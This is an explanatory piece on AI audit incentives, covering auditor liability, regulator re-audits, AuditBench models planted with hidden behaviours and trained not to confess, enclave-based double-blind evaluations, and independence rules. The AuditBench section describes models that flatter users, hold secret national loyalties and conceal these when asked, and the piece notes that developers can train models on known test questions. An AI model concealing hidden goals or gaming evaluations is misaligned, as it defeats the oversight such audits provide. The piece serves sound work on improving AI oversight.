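Suppose a small auditor can save $200,000 by skipping part of a $500,000 audit. In one audit in 100, the client later causes serious harm and the victims sue the auditor. In those cases, a court finds the auditor negligent 60% of the time if it skipped the work and 10% of the time if it didn't. Skipping the work then raises its chance of paying damages by only half a percentage point, so damages would have to exceed $40 million to deter it. A judgment of that size could close a small nonprofit, and even careful auditors would sometimes face one.

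Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors would respond by refusing to examine the riskiest systems, where an outside check is most useful. They also worry that a developer might sue an auditor over an honest report that hurt its sales or share price. If auditors can be sued for harsh reports but not for lenient ones, they have a reason to be lenient.

They recommend protecting auditors who work in good faith and follow recognised good practice, as long as somebody remains liable for the harm. This seems right, although "good practice" means little until there are agreed standards for AI audits.

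Auditors can be penalized for bad work even if it never leads to an accident. If another auditor repeats one audit in five and always notices skipped work, a penalty of just over $1 million is enough to deter the auditor in the example. If the second auditor notices only half the time, the penalty has to exceed $2 million. Both amounts are far below the $40 million needed to deter the auditor through lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the one that oversees US accounting firms, with the power to inspect auditors, fine them and withdraw their accreditation. They suggest repeating audits as one way for it to judge quality.

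### Planting flaws for auditors to find

Two competent evaluators can disagree about an AI model, so repeating an audit doesn't always settle who was right. One way around this is to plant a flaw in a model and see whether the auditor finds it, since whoever planted the flaw knows the right answer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), a team that included Anthropic researchers, built 56 models for this purpose in *AuditBench*. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on example conversations that showed it and others on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess when asked.

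The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the chat format.

Several details matter for auditing:

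- Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. The best tool found more than 80% of the behaviours learned from documents but helped much less with those learned from conversations. An auditor's score on planted flaws may therefore say little about its chance of finding a real one.
- Seeing inside the model helped less than expected. Tools that used its internal activity did worse overall than the best tools that used only its answers, and one of them cut the success rate to 22.3%. Deeper access is worth more when auditors know how to use it.
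- Different tests caught different things. When the agent could also read summaries from a separate automated audit, it spotted models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17. But it recognised a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 attempts, down from 60. This supports hiring auditors who use different methods.

The scoring was generous, because the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A human auditor who reported ten suspicions about every model would raise too many false alarms to be useful. A test for licensing auditors should therefore include some models with no planted flaw.

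The test should also include enough models to separate skill from luck. An auditor that finds 60% of planted flaws on average could easily find from 50% to 70% in a test with 20 models. Such a test can distinguish it from an auditor that finds 30% on average, but not from one that finds 50%.

A regulator could mix models with planted flaws into an auditor's normal work, so that the auditor wouldn't know which ones were tests. Customers could then recognise a strict auditor even if its clients were careful and it had few real failures to report. Withdrawable payments would also work better, because the regulator would know about every planted flaw that an auditor missed.

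Planted flaws test an auditor's skill with models better than its honesty towards clients. An auditor could find every planted flaw and still leave a paying client's failure out of its report, unless it thought the client might be part of the test. Planted flaws also don't show whether the auditor would notice a developer breaking its own safety rules, so documents and interviews would still need repeat checks.

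### Tests that the developer can't see

A developer that knows an evaluator's questions in advance can train its model to answer them well. An evaluator that tests a model through the developer's API has to send its questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could in principle read them. The alternative has been for the developer to give the evaluator the model's weights, which developers almost never do.

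In the summer of 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit run by Miles Brundage, tested a way around this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to MINT Research, both sides first approved the code that would run, and then the model and AVERI's encrypted questions went into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory outsiders can't read. The hardware produced evidence that only the approved code was running, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions.

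*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the evaluator can't see the model's weights and Google can't see the test questions. "Double-blind" here doesn't mean that the developer's identity is hidden from the auditor. Hiding the questions is the part that helps deterrence, because the developer can't prepare for those particular questions. A second auditor could also reuse them for a back-check, since the developer still wouldn't have seen them.

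In the pilot, AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because some of Google's code was too complex or too secret for AVERI to inspect, and Google's own services signed and verified the evidence about what was running. Flash-Lite was small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and the organisers haven't yet repeated the pilot with a large frontier model. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, according to the technical report, but the legal agreements and code review took a lot of work.

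AVERI took no payment for the test. It accepts no money from frontier developers, though several of them, including Google DeepMind, give it free use of their models. It gave Google its findings in confidence, and nobody published a safety score. That is reasonable for a trial of the method, but a sealed test with a secret result would do little to deter a developer from releasing an unsafe model.

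### Cheaper rules

Some safeguards don't require a new fund or an insurance market. The simplest is a public register of every audit engagement, which the developer and auditor would have to update when they sign the contract, not when the report comes out. If an audit ended early, readers would see that it had started and could ask why it stopped. This would make audit shopping harder and cost very little. Brundage and colleagues would also standardise the contracts, so that a developer couldn't play auditors off against each other over access or the right to publish.

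Cooling-off periods limit how soon people can move between a developer and its auditor, because an auditor may go easy on a former or future employer. California's new rules do little about future employers. A long ban on former employees would shrink an already small pool of auditors, so Brundage and colleagues suggest letting them do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no recent ties to the company. They also say that lead auditors shouldn't own shares in the company they audit, and they cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings.

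Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's income. Frontier AI has so few developers that auditors would find it hard to stay under those limits. An auditor with five frontier clients, each paying the same amount, would need a quarter of its income from elsewhere to keep each client at 15%, and half to keep each at 10%. It could earn that income by auditing smaller AI companies or testing models for banks and hospitals.

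An auditor shouldn't sell other services to the developers it audits. A rule like the EU's for platform auditors could cover partnerships like Accenture's with Anthropic. But the large professional firms, which could add staff to the field fastest, are also the most likely to have other business with AI companies, and some would probably keep their consulting work rather than audit.
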